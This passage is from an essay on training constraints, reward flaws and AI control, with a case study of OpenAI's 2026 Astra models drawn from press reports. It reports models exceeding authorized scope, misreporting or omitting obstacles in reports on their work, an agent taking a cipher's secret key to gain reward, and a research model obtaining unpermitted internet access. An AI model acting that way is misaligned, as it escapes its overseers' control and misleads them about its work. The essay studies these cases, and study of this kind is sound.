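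A trust region can make a flawed reward more dangerous by making the optimizer more reliable. The optimizer then gets further toward whatever the reward favors, as Qi and colleagues saw with a learned reward model. The argument that gradual training prevents surprising solutions therefore depends mostly on what the model tries during training. Gradual training offers little protection once the model has tried something bad and been rewarded for it.

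### What happens when the reward improves

When a constraint helps by compensating for a defect, fixing the defect removes the reason to keep the constraint. Many developers dropped the KL penalty toward a reference policy once they had verifiable rewards, and lost whatever safety it had provided. This weakens the hope that capabilities research will keep producing safety properties as a by-product, since developers who adopt a constraint to improve performance will drop it when it no longer does.

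The need for control doesn't fade at the same rate. A reward can be good enough to train a very capable agent and still overlook conduct that matters, as when the TMax agent took a secret key from a cipher's code. Developers can't easily tell a correct reward from one that is wrong in rare cases. Control partly protects against errors that nobody has found, and a policy's average score is weak evidence of whether that protection is still necessary.

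In principle, a better reward could remove the conflict. If the true reward counted every harm in full, the best-performing policy would also be the one people should want, and a further restriction could only make it worse. In the table, a company that bore the full cost of 100 would choose to ask about all 200 risky actions without any rule. But it is hard to know whether a reward does count every harm in full.

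The trend could also reverse. As agents take on longer projects whose results are hard to check, developers may again have to rely on rewards they don't trust, and a penalty toward a reference policy could become worth using again. Even then, the penalty that gives the best performance isn't necessarily the one that safety requires.

### OpenAI's Astra models

The 2026 events at OpenAI concern the behavior of AI systems and decisions about training and deployment. They didn't test KL penalties or trust regions, though both sides can find support in them.

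In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model didn't always accurately disclose what it had done in tests and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. OpenAI held back a product because the model lacked a constraint, much as defenders of constraints would predict.

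OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. This fits the view that alignment and capability can improve together. However, the evaluations were OpenAI's own, and two models from different generations differ in much more than their constraints.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, drew the opposite lesson from GPT-6.1. Rai quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was still difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A folder may be locked because of a technical fault or because the agent isn't allowed to open it, and an agent trained to persist will sometimes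 guess wrong. OpenAI still had to investigate why the model had become worse at staying in scope, so nobody had shown that greater persistence was the cause.

Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 17 to 47 days later than an October launch would have been. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new model beat rival Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Safer behavior and commercial success were evidently compatible to some degree. But according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, though it performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, so OpenAI evidently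 accepted a level of candor that may not have been the highest available.

OpenAI's restraint slowed its work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller ones.

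A second pause, in September, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In Leike's terms, these delays are a time-to-deployment tax. The September pause can also be attributed to too little control, because it followed a research model gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

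Together, these decisions show that a leading developer in a close race will accept a delay of weeks for safety, but not how it would act if the delay were a year or if the unsafe behavior didn't bother customers.

GPT-6.2 also has something like the dial in the invented example. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests that developers tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before taking irreversible or destructive actions. Developers can also give it a tool for asking a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

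A tool like that could change which setting is best. If it reduced the cost of a request in the table from 0.1 to 0.02, asking about the 20 riskiest actions would be worth 990.6 to the company, and asking about all 200 risky ones would be worth 996. A company that cared only about its own results would then choose to ask about all 200, the setting with no unauthorized actions. But the example assumes that the person always notices the problem, and someone who receives 200 requests a day may start approving them without reading them.
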